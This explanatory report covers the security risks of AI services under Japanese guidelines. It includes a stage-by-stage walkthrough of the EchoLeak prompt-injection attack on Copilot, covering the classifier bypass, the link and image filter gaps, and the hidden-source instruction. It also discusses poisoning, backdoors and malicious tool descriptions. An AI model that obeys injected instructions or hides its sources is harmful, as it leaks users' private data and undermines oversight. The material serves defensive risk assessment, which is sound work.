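# Managing the security risks of AI services as new attacks appear

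## What an AI service is and what counts as an external attack on it

An AI service is software containing a trained model that a company runs for users. Examples include a chatbot that answers an online shop's customers, an assistant that summarises contracts for a law firm, and a coding tool that edits files on a programmer's machine. Managing the security of such a service means finding out how someone could make it leak information, misbehave or stop, judging how likely and harmful each of these would be, and choosing defences accordingly.

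A company settles most of an AI service's design before release, when it can defend only against attacks that people already know about or can imagine. Attackers keep inventing new methods after that. The Japanese security firm Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions (MBSD) told a government expert group in *プロンプトインジェクションの対策* (2025) that defences against hostile prompts can become outdated and need continual review. A working group of the Japan Network Security Association (JNSA) produced *CISOがおさえておきたいAIセキュリティの基本* (2026), an introduction to AI security for chief information security officers, and the group's leader expected parts of the text to be out of date on the day it appeared.

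Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body, publishes a yearly list of the ten main security threats to organisations. Cyber risks related to the use of AI entered the list for the first time in 2026, ranking third behind ransomware and attacks through suppliers, according to conference slides from NTT DOCOMO BUSINESS (2026). This category covers the use of AI generally, so its ranking does not show how many attacks target AI services.

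### The parts of a service and the companies behind it

The shop's support assistant is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces a reply by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. The shop adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that goes to the model with every customer's question, such as an instruction to discuss only orders and products. Because the model's training did not include yesterday's price list, the software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

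A tool is a function outside the model that the system can call, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out such actions to pursue a goal. A guardrail is a separate check that inspects the model's input or output and can block either. MBSD's drawing of a chatbot also includes a user interface and an orchestrator, the program that passes text between the interface, the model, the database and outside websites. Both are ordinary software, and an attacker can also attack the service through them.

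The AI system is the model together with its data, prompts, tools and connected programs. The AI service is what customers get when the shop runs that system. It includes people, such as the member of staff who reads the alerts at night and the help desk that takes a complaint about a strange answer. Some of the most useful defences rely on these people, and a provider that thinks only about software will leave them out.

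An AI service usually involves several companies. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, sorts them into three roles. An AI developer trains or adjusts the model and builds the AI system. An AI provider puts that system into a product, an application or a business process and offers it to others as a service. An AI business user uses the resulting service in its work. The Guidelines call private customers "non-business users" and set out duties towards them, but do not assign them any duties.

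One company can hold two or more of these roles, and the shop's role can change depending on what it buys. If it builds the assistant itself around a model rented from an AI laboratory, the shop is the provider. If it buys a finished chatbot from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the shop is a business user. These roles determine who can fix which parts of the service. According to the two ministries, developers generally look after the technical interface to the model and the infrastructure it runs on, while providers look after the user interface and the links to existing business systems, though practice varies. A provider that rents its model often cannot retrain it, but it can still change the system prompt, the documents, the tools, the access rights and the monitoring.

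### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

Security specialists distinguish three properties that an attack can damage. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. The assistant breaches it by giving one customer another customer's address. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their owner intended. Someone who slips a false returns policy into the document store damages integrity and makes every later answer about returns wrong. Availability means that the service works when people need it. The sponge attack, one of eleven known attack types in the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide *Securing AI Systems*, is a threat to availability specific to AI systems. An attacker sends inputs that make the model use far more computing power than a normal question would, so that other customers wait or the provider's bill rises.

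In everyday speech, people mix up threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is a possible source of harm, such as a fraudster who wants refunds that the shop does not owe him. A vulnerability is a weakness he could use, such as a refund tool that pays whatever amount the model's output contains, with no other program checking the figure. An attack is his attempt to get the refunds.

Risk guides security spending. SP 800-30, the risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. The Japanese ministries use the same two factors, which they call impact and probability. Considering only one of them is misleading. Customers will sooner or later get the assistant to write a rude poem about the shop, but the only harm would be brief embarrassment. A message that triggers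 refunds to thousands of accounts may be improbable and still deserve most of the security budget.

The definition also explains why a provider has to care about attack methods that nobody has yet tried on its service. When a researcher publishes a new method, the service and its weakness don't change, but someone is more likely to exploit the weakness, so the risk rises.

### Which attacks are external

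The ministries refer to attacks "from the outside" without defining the phrase. A usable definition of an external attack is a deliberate attempt by someone outside the provider to make an AI service leak information, misbehave or stop, by any route. Some cases are hard to classify under this definition.

Whether an attack on an AI service counts as external depends on whose risk one is estimating. If an employee attacks a chatbot that the company runs for internal use, the company is the provider and the attack is an insider's. Security planners have long treated insiders as a separate problem, and leaks through insider wrongdoing have their own entry, ranked seventh, on the IPA's 2026 list. But if a software firm supplies the chatbot as a service, the employee is an outsider to that firm, which has to count the same attack as external.

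Outsiders can also attack an internal chatbot. They can steal a staff login, or email the company a file that ends up among the documents the chatbot searches. An expert group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) used an internal chatbot with RAG as one of the two example services in its draft report of December 2025.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developer or provider set it up to refuse. A customer who deliberately jailbreaks an assistant meets the definition of an external attacker, because they act on purpose and from outside, and the service misbehaves. This is true even if the result appears only in their own chat window and seems to harm nobody. The low stakes belong in the risk estimate, and the consequences may spread further if the assistant can pay refunds or open other customers' records. A customer who triggers the same behaviour by accident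 has found a vulnerability but has not attacked the service. A tester who provokes it with the provider's permission is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

JNSA's working group distinguishes protecting AI from countering its misuse, and both from cyberattacks that AI itself carries out. If a customer jailbreaks an assistant to produce a convincing phishing email and then sends it, two of these categories apply, because breaking the assistant's rules is an attack on the service and sending the email is a crime against someone else. The provider's security programme deals with the jailbreak, and in doing so may well prevent the crime.

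Copying a model is harder to classify. A competitor pays for access, sends many thousands of ordinary-looking questions and trains its own model on the answers, which *Securing AI Systems* lists as model extraction. The service keeps running, and each request may be one it is meant to answer. But this is still an attempt to make the service leak, because the competitor is deliberately taking behaviour that somebody paid to train into the model and that the provider or developer keeps to itself. The signs are the purpose and volume of the requests, so a provider that inspects them one at a time will probably miss the attack.

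In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the AI service will process, and need never visit the service. For example, a supplier's PDF might contain a line in white type that instructs any AI processing the file to send the conversation to an outside address. If an employee uploads the file in good faith, the model may follow the line as if the employee had written it. A provider that monitored only its login page and chat box would not notice the attack. The security company Trend Micro, in *多層的なプロンプトインジェクション表現によるLLMの防御*, traces the danger to untrusted text that enters the model's input from documents, web pages and search results. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. The attack is external because the person who wrote the line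 is outside the company, even though an employee uploaded the file. The definition includes the words "by whatever route" to cover such cases.

Finally, an engineer at the shop leaves a folder of chat logs open to the whole web. This is a vulnerability, and also a leak if a passer-by opens the folder, but it is not an attack because there is no attacker. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) likewise lists attacks on AI systems and leaks of confidential information as separate risks. The mistake becomes an external attack once somebody searches for such folders and takes their contents. The difference is slight for customers, and a provider would be foolish to exclude configuration errors from its security work just because they don't count as attacks.

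### The provider's task in Japan's guidelines

Security is the fifth of ten principles in the two ministries' Guidelines. Under this principle, developers, providers and business users should all keep the behaviour of AI from being "unintentionally altered or stopped by unauthorized manipulations".

Under the first heading, on security measures, businesses should maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability and "take reasonable measures based on the technological level at the time". They should understand the characteristics of their systems, check whether the connections between systems are in order, and recognise that nobody can eliminate every vulnerability, because tiny changes to the data a model processes may lead to unintended decisions. Under the second heading, on recent developments, the ministries write that outsiders find new ways to attack AI systems and services every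 day, and that businesses should check what they need to watch for.

The standard is therefore reasonable effort, and what counts as reasonable changes with the technology. A successful attack does not by itself prove that a provider fell short, and a defence that was reasonable at launch may no longer be reasonable two years later, even if the service has not changed. The wording of the principle is slightly uneven. Its opening sentence covers alteration and stoppage, but a competitor who copies a model causes neither, so the principle covers copying only through the word "confidentiality".

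The part of the Guidelines for providers adds two items. When implementing the system, providers should adopt security measures that suit the characteristics of the technologies in use, an approach known as security by design. Once the service is running, they should "identify trends in the latest risks and matters requiring attention in each provision step", because new attack methods are numerous. The provisional English translation continues with "discuss to deal with vulnerabilities", but the verb in the Japanese original, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), is 検討する, to consider. The ministries therefore ask providers to follow the trends and consider dealing with vulnerabilities, but do not tell them to fix any.

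The two ministries describe the Guidelines as non-binding "soft law", partly because, they say, legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules might inhibit innovation. Instead of fixed duties, they recommend a risk-based approach, in which a business estimates the impact and probability of harm for its own field and use and sets the strength of its measures accordingly. They also consider excessive measures a mistake, since these may discourage the use of AI or reduce its benefits.

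The ministries also treat the Guidelines as a "living document". They issued the first version in April 2024, version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. A newsletter from the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) still described version 1.2 as the latest that June. The ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1"* (2025) already contains, word for word, the security principle's call for reasonable measures and its sentence about attack methods that multiply daily. For technical detail, a footnote in version 1.2 refers readers to 総務省's *AI のセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (2026), a separate guideline issued the same month.

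The main part of the Guidelines leaves the provider to decide how often to look for new attacks, where to look, and whether a discovery matters to its own service. Developers get slightly more help, because a footnote to their item on new attack methods in the Japanese original recommends the IPA's web pages on AI as a source of information. The provider's item has no such footnote.

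## How an AI system's technology opens it to attack

Most attacks on AI services exploit abilities that engineers deliberately built. The shop's assistant follows written instructions, looks up documents, calls tools and gives detailed answers, and an attacker can misuse each of these abilities. A provider can therefore work out much of its exposure before an attack by listing its system's features.

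### Two ways of sorting the attacks

The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts attacks by technical method. *Securing AI Systems* lists eleven types: model extraction, gathering information about training data, model poisoning, data poisoning, evasion, energy-latency attacks (sponge attacks), prompt stealing, prompt injection, code injection, adversarial fine-tuning and rowhammer. The institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) adds a twelfth, knowledge poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material among the documents a system looks up. For this edition, the institute reviewed papers from four large security conferences held in 2025 and included 64 of them. It kept all eleven older types but renamed three to broaden them. Rowhammer, a way of corrupting memory chips, now belongs to a broader type called side-channel attacks.

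NIST's own catalogue, AI 100-2, sorts attacks first by whether the target system is predictive (it classifies or scores things) or generative, and then by what the attacker wants: to damage availability, integrity or privacy, to misuse the system, or to get in through a supplier. *Securing AI Systems* criticises this arrangement because one attack can appear in several places. Model poisoning, for instance, has three identification numbers. The Japanese guide also reports no entry in NIST's catalogue for code injection or adversarial fine-tuning. NIST's order suits a provider that starts from a harm it fears, such as a privacy breach, while the Japanese order is easier to use for one that starts from a diagram of its own system.

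The institute's list of twelve types leaves out conventional attacks, even when the target is an AI model. For example, it does not include stealing a copy of a model file through a flaw in a network device.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a customer asks a shop's AI assistant a question, the software joins the system prompt, the question and any retrieved documents into one long sequence of tokens, which the model then continues. Engineers can insert markers to show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. Nothing inside the model guarantees that it will follow the system prompt and treat the rest only as information.

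Older software had a similar weakness, but its solution has no equivalent for language models. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the text from the form to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

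In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile instructions and needs only access to the chat box. *Securing AI Systems* treats jailbreaks as the same kind of attack, since "prompt injection" describes the method and "jailbreak" the result. Jailbreaks also exploit the fact that a model's refusals are mostly learned in training, which may not have covered an unusual wording, a role-play or a rare language. Attackers with more resources can automate the search for such wordings. If the developer has published the model's parameters, attackers can also calculate which input makes a forbidden answer more likely.

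Indirect prompt injection, such as the line of white text in the supplier's PDF, requires even less access. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the CV. The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system, but the hidden line reaches the model in the same input as the recruiter's instructions.

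Prompt injection can damage all three security properties. It can harm confidentiality by exposing the system prompt or private documents, and integrity by altering answers or records. In 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute added an availability harm, "unintended refusal", in which planted text makes a service refuse legitimate requests.

### Retrieved documents

In a common form of RAG, software splits documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It converts the customer's question in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness between a question's embedding *q* and a chunk's embedding *d* is cosine similarity, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. This measure reflects what a chunk is about, but not who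 wrote it or whether it is true.

Knowledge poisoning is an attack on integrity in which someone plants false information in the documents an AI system searches. Suppose a shop's assistant searches product reviews as well as the shop's own policies, and an attacker posts a review stating that the shop now refunds used goods. Because the review contains no instruction, even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still repeat the false claim. The attacker needs only a way to add or alter a document in the collection, though some published methods also send the system many questions to learn how it ranks documents.

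The program that creates the embeddings and the model that writes the answer may also interpret a text differently. Itay Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security tested this with one of OpenAI's embedding models. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) reports that altering some characters in a text could lower its similarity to the original to 0.7, below the score for two unrelated phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science. The team expected a language model to understand the altered text anyway. If so, an attacker could alter copies of one message so that their embeddings fall near many different topics, then wait for somebody to ask about any of them.

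Retrieval also puts confidentiality at risk. An attacker who asks ordinary questions may be able to infer whether a particular document is in the collection. More directly, if the search runs with the shop's access rights instead of the customer's, a well-chosen question may return someone else's order.

### Tools and connectors

A language model only produces text. To pay a refund, it writes a request in an agreed format, and another program carries out the request. Whoever controls the model's output therefore controls the tool. According to David C, the worst possible damage is the same as if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a component with extensive rights uses them on behalf of someone who has few. An assistant that can refund any order to any account is a much more valuable target than one that can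 only look up a single order.

As before, the attacker needs a route into the model's input, and also a tool worth exploiting. The attack may compromise any of the three security properties, depending on what the tool does. For a language model that turns requests into database operations, the institute's guide lists both data leakage and data corruption as risks.

Connectors give attackers another route. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and when to use it, and this description enters the model's token stream with everything else. A dishonest supplier can put instructions in the description, such as an instruction to pass customer details to the tool whenever the model sends an email. The supplier could also offer a harmless description first and change it after the provider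 approves the connector.

The code behind a connector can also have more familiar kinds of software flaws. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI, has a September 2026 entry on a flaw in the official Python toolkit for MCP. The flaw let malicious servers redirect the login procedure and steal credentials without having to fool a language model.

Some familiar controls also work less well when an agent gives the commands. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, described cases in a talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already contained every command the agent needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent.

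### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. The attack combined weaknesses in the language model with ordinary features of web pages. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

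*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an attacker outside a company cannot question its Copilot directly but can email an employee.

The email first had to reach the model. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox along with internal files and Teams chats, so its searches covered a stranger's message as well as company documents. The researchers wrote one long email with many sections, each titled as a guide to a common office topic and containing the instructions. When the employee asked Copilot about one of those topics, it was likely to retrieve part of the email. People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot.

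Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model to catch prompt injections. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The classifier used wording to separate hostile instructions from normal text, which is difficult because normal office email is also full of polite requests.

The stranger's email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its input. This worked because Copilot combined the email with internal files and gave both the same level of trust. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few permissions using a program with more permissions to open files for it.

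The researchers then needed a way to get the information out. Copilot could not send email, so they made it write a web link with the secret inside the address. Anyone who followed the link would send the secret to the attacker's server. Copilot filtered outside links from its answers, but Markdown, the notation it used for formatting, allows several ways of writing a link. The filter missed the kind that puts the address on a separate line, so the chat window displayed those links.

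The employee still had to click the link. The researchers replaced it with an image, which a browser fetches automatically, and the same gap in the filter let the image through. The designers had chosen to let the chat window load images from addresses that the model had written.

Microsoft had one more barrier, a list of the domains from which the page could load images. The attacker's domain was not on it. The researchers searched the permitted domains and found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only after the employee accepted an invitation. A Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser contacted Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's. The list permitted whole domains, including one with a service that forwarded requests to anyone.

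Finally, the email included an instruction to its "recipient" not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot normally cites its sources, but text in a source could make it omit that source. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image in the answer.

Everything in the model's input was at risk, including the chat history and any retrieved files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real target. The official record, as copied in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability. The low integrity rating fits the attack better than Ravia's claim of a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity.

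Ravia, whose company sells guardrails, also presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) instead called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which injected instructions hide private data in a link. The main difference was that the victim did not have to click the link.

Microsoft has since fixed other Copilot flaws with the same general label, command injection that discloses information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records one from October 2025, also scored 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) records another from March 2026, scored 7.1, which required some action by the user. The shared label does not prove that these flaws worked like EchoLeak, but it suggests that closing one attack chain left others open.

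### Is prompt injection a permanent weakness?

In a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that prompt injection may never go away. Injection attacks succeed because software confuses data with instructions. Engineers fixed earlier kinds by enforcing a separation the technology already had, such as the one between a database's commands and its stored values. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and markers around outside text all try to add one on top of this process. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and expects the risk to remain, however good the product that claims to stop it.

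Fogel made much the same case in a conference talk in June 2026, pointing out that models process everything as a single token sequence with no reliable boundary between levels of privilege. He contributes to OWASP, an organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Headlines presented his talk as a warning from OWASP, but the talk did not make his view the organisation's position.

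The standard reply is that a structural weakness can still be made much less dangerous. Developers can train a model to put the provider's instructions first, and they can mark outside text to make injection harder. Designers can also limit what the system can do. One proposal that David C likes is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an assistant handling a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger. He argues both that the weakness is structural and that its danger can be reduced, so there is less dispute than the headlines suggest.

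There is still dispute about how far to rely on a defence that usually works. Suppose a trained model resists 99 injection attempts in 100 and the attempts are independent. An attacker who makes *n* attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts. A parameterised query, by contrast, is as reliable against the hundredth attempt as against the first. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Training alone is therefore poor protection if the shop's assistant can pay unlimited refunds, though it may be adequate for an assistant that only discusses shoe sizes.

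The argument has a gap, because the lack of a boundary in today's models does not prove that nobody will ever build a model with one. David C hedges by writing of "current" models and of what is "very possible". But providers have to secure the models available now. EchoLeak also partly supports the reply. The injection got through because of how language models work, but the data got out because of a link filter, automatic image loading and a permissive list of domains, all of which engineers can fix completely.

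An AI system is in danger of leaking data when it combines access to private information, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three should reduce the danger. Fogel considers this a useful rule of thumb but warns that some attacks need only two of them. For example, a fraudster who wants a refund does not need to read anyone's private data.

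### Decisions and costs that depend on the input

A trained classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". Its training examples cover only a tiny part of those inputs, so the boundary between regions often falls where the developers did not intend. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input just enough to move it across that boundary. The best-known example in *Securing AI Systems* is a photograph of a panda that a model classified as a gibbon after changes too small to see. An attacker can calculate such changes from the model's parameters or, if the parameters are unknown, search for changes that work by submitting many variations and watching the results.

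Evasion mainly harms integrity. It matters to chatbot providers because guardrails are often classifiers, and each one added is another model to attack. Attackers can also alter the explanation given for a model's decision, such as a coloured map showing which part of an image influenced it. Staff who check the map would then approve the wrong decision with more confidence.

The amount of computing may depend on the input too. Serving a normal web page takes roughly the same amount of computing each time, but a language model repeats its calculation for every token it writes, and an agent may call tools many times before it stops. An energy-latency attack exploits this to make the service slow or unavailable, and the attacker often needs only a normal account. If the shop pays for its model by the token, its bill can grow while the assistant appears to work normally. Someone who can tamper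 with a model before the provider installs it can make the model do unnecessary computing.

### What answers reveal

Model extraction is an attack that copies a model by collecting its answers in bulk, since each answer carries some information about the model. Depending on the method, the attacker may reproduce only the model's behaviour or may recover its structure, training settings or some parameters. Exact confidence scores help the attacker more than labels alone. The attacker can also practise evasion on the copy as often as they like, without appearing in anyone's logs. Companies use much the same method, with permission, to make cheaper copies of their own large models, which is called distillation.

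An AI service's answers can also expose its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in that data. They train several imitation models on data they control, so they know which records each model was trained on. They then train another model to recognise how outputs differ between records that were in the training data and records that were not, and apply it to the real service's outputs. If the service was trained on records of loan defaults, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they defaulted.

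Related methods infer a missing detail about a person, estimate a statistic about the whole dataset, or reconstruct a typical or actual training example. Data extraction aims to recover exact text from the training data. *Securing AI Systems* describes how Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with a language model. They gave the model openings that might precede private information, generated many continuations, and used membership inference to pick out those it had memorised.

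All of these attacks harm confidentiality. Most require many queries, but a few need only ordinary access. Whose confidential information is at risk depends on who trained the model. A shop that rents a general model exposes mainly the developer's data. If the shop fine-tunes that model on old customer chats, it puts its own customers' data at risk.

In prompt stealing, an attacker infers a prompt from the output it produced. In one method for AI-generated pictures, a captioning model predicts the subject and a classifier predicts the words that set the style. These prompts have commercial value because artists sell them. The 2026 edition of the institute's guide extends this category of attack to text, including the instructions a provider wrote for its application.

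### Learning from outside data

Developers train models on more text than anyone can check, and much of it comes from the public web. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to this text that make the model wrong in general, wrong about a chosen subject, or wrong only when a particular trigger appears. The last kind, called a backdoor, is hard to find because the model passes every test that does not include the trigger. Poisoning mainly harms the model's integrity, but some poisoned data makes a model leak its other training examples, and some prevents a developer from later removing a person's data from the model.

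Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text. This undermines the assumption that a large volume of clean data protects a model. It does not show that 250 web pages could take over a leading commercial model, because those models are far larger and the backdoor in these experiments only made the models produce gibberish.

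When a service keeps learning from its users, attackers can tamper with its training data by using the service. If a shop retrains its assistant on conversations that customers rated highly, customers can write the training data and supply the ratings that select it.

Attackers may also interfere with the training itself. Model poisoning changes the training program or the finished parameters, and can make a model memorise far more than it should. Adversarial fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further to undo its refusals or bring back private information. An outsider can try this on any service that lets customers fine-tune a model. The institute now calls this type of attack "post-training model manipulation", because removing parts of a model or making it "unlearn" things can have similar effects.

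### Models, packages and servers from elsewhere

Few providers build everything themselves, and model files from others can be dangerous to load. Some popular formats, including Python's pickle, are designed to allow program code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. In code injection, an attacker puts hostile code into a model, uploads it to a public repository and waits for others to download it. The attack works with any kind of model and may give the attacker control of the whole machine, which endangers all three security properties. Newer formats that hold only the parameters prevent code injection, but not backdoors in the parameters.

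Software packages carry the same danger. IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年 6月号* (2026), a Japanese newsletter on AI security, lists the March 2026 compromise of Axios among incidents affecting the safety of AI. Axios is a general-purpose package that programs use to request data over the web, and AI services can depend on it too. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), a weaker source because it is unsigned, reports compromised versions of PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models.

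The same digest describes a critical flaw in vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. An attacker could take over the server by giving it the address of a malicious video. More basic mistakes are common. Trend Micro's *TrendAI™ AIセキュリティレポート2026* (2026) found many AI servers directly open to the internet, some running outdated software without proper protection. An attacker may not need a carefully written prompt to compromise such a server.

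Hardware is the hardest part of an AI system to reach. Rowhammer attacks access rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. A single flipped bit can badly damage a model's performance, and patterns of flips can reveal some of its parameters. In other side-channel attacks, the attacker learns about questions and answers from traces in a processor's cache. The attacker usually needs some access to the same machine, so these attacks concern the company that hosts the model more than the shop that rents it.

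### From design feature to attack

A provider can see which attacks its system is exposed to by finding the system's features in the table. The letters after each attack are the Japan AI Safety Institute's 2026 labels. In the last column, C stands for confidentiality, I for integrity and A for availability.

| Design feature | Attacks it makes possible | What the attacker needs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
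| Instructions and data share one token stream | Direct and indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks (H) | Access to the chat box, or a place to leave text that the model will process | C, I, A |
| The system looks up documents | Knowledge poisoning (L), indirect prompt injection (H), inferring what the collection contains (B) | A way to add or change a document, or to ask questions | C, I, A |
| Model output triggers tools, links or images | Hijacked actions and data leaks through prompt injection (H) | A route into the model's input and a useful tool or way out | C, I, A |
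| Third parties supply connectors | Malicious tool descriptions (H), theft of credentials | A connector that the provider installs | C, I, A |
| A trained classifier makes a decision | Evasion (E) | Many attempts, or knowledge of the model | I, A |
| Computing cost depends on the input | Energy-latency attacks (F) | Ordinary access | A |
| Answers are detailed and plentiful | Model extraction (A), inference or extraction of training data (B), prompt stealing (G) | Usually many queries; sometimes a single output | C |
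| The model learns from outside or user data | Data poisoning (D) | A way to get examples into the training data | C, I, A |
| Others can alter the model or its training | Model poisoning (C), post-training manipulation (J) | Access to the training program, model or fine-tuning function | C, I, A |
| The provider loads outside models and packages | Code injection (I), compromised software | A file or package that the provider downloads | C, I, A |
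| The model runs on shared or reachable hardware | Side-channel attacks, including rowhammer (K) | Access to the machine, its memory or its cache | C, I |
| Ordinary servers and interfaces surround the model | Conventional attacks, outside the institute's list | An unpatched flaw, open port or stolen login | C, I, A |

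## Assessing the risk to a particular service

A provider that knows which attacks its technology allows still has to work out which of them matter for its service. For example, an assistant that discusses shoe sizes and one that issues refunds can be open to the same attacks but carry very different risks.

### The steps of an assessment

The provider first draws a diagram of the system's components, such as the interface, the orchestrator, the model, the document store and the tools, with an arrow wherever data passes from one to another. It also notes which company runs each component. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a free guide with more than 170 contributors, recommends recording responsibilities for each component instead of for the whole product. Responsibilities can differ even within a single request, which may pass through a rented model, a classifier on the provider's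 own server and a fine-tuned embedding model.

The provider then marks every arrow that can carry an outsider's text. The chat box is an obvious source, but incoming mail, product reviews, web pages, suppliers' files and the descriptions of third-party tools are easier to overlook. The provider judges each arrow by who could have written the text, since an employee may upload a stranger's file.

The provider should next list what the system can read and do. The OWASP guide describes this as what the model can "read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges". The provider should base the list on the permissions set on its databases and tools. It should not count a system prompt instruction to keep out of the payroll folder as a restriction, because an attacker may get the model to ignore it.

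An attack scenario connects a marked entry point to something on that list. One sentence is usually enough if it names the attacker, the route and the harm. For example, a customer posts a review containing a false returns policy, the assistant repeats it to other customers, and the shop pays refunds it does not owe. Writing scenarios this way also rules out harms that have no route, such as price changes made through an assistant that has no tool for changing prices.

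For each scenario, the provider rates how much harm a successful attack would do and how likely one is within a stated period, such as a year. The levels need definitions, or people will use "medium" to mean different things. A small company might call harm low if staff could fix the damage within a day, medium if the company could absorb the loss, and high if the attack exposed many people's data or caused a large, irreversible loss. It might call likelihood low if the attacker needs unusual access or luck, medium if ordinary access is enough but the attack takes skill or many attempts, and high if anyone can try and simple methods often work.

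The provider then decides what to do about each scenario. It can drop the feature, add defences, pass part of the cost to a supplier or insurer, or accept the risk. Afterwards it rates the scenario again with the defences in place and records what risk remains, who accepted it and on what assumptions. For example, a rating might assume that the assistant cannot see payment records. If an engineer later connects those records, colleagues can find the ratings that no longer hold.

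### Two factors and two threats in Japan's technical guideline

Japan's communications ministry, 総務省, uses the same two ratings in its technical guideline of March 2026. The ministry tells developers and providers to decide case by case which threats to counter. Impact depends on what the application is for, and covers the kind of damage (lost business, lost trust), how far it spreads and how serious it is. Likelihood depends on whether an attacker can carry out the attack and on the system's surroundings, such as its outside connections and the kind of users it has.

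Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications added these examples of surroundings in response to a comment from the consultancy PwC during a public consultation. PwC had said that providers can judge impact fairly easily, from the money and the number of users involved, but would find likelihood hard to analyse. Connections and users show who has the opportunity to attack, but not how many people will try or how often they will succeed.

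The guideline concentrates on prompt injection and denial of service (making a service too slow or too expensive to run). The ministry considers these attacks relatively likely because an attacker can carry out both simply by entering prompts. It lists data poisoning, tampered models and model extraction under "other threats" because they require preparation, such as contaminating data in advance, or persistent access to the model. Four organisations, including Fujitsu and Rakuten, asked for a clearer justification. The ministry repeated its argument and added, without citing evidence, that it also considered the impact of prompt injection and denial of service large.

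The argument fits direct prompt injection and denial of service well, but it fits indirect prompt injection less well, because that attacker first has to get a document or web page into the model's input. Cisco agreed in its comment that both threats were likely but thought many others were just as easy to carry out. For example, a shop that retrains its assistant on conversations customers rated highly has made data poisoning easy, and should rank that threat higher, regardless of the ministry's general order.

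Fujitsu also wanted the guideline to name the assets that need protection, such as customer data and model parameters. The ministry declined because the assets vary with a system's purpose and the terms on which the provider offers it. Each provider therefore has to draw up its own list.

### An internal chatbot and a public chatbot

The ministry works through two example services. For each, it draws the data flows, names the main attack scenarios and suggests defences, but it does not rate harm or likelihood.

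In the ministry's first example, employees ask a chatbot questions, and it searches an internal document store and answers with a rented model. Suppose the company is a manufacturer and the store holds contracts, personnel files and designs. Text written by outsiders can enter the store in any file from a supplier or job applicant. The chatbot can read the whole store, but it can only write answers to employees.

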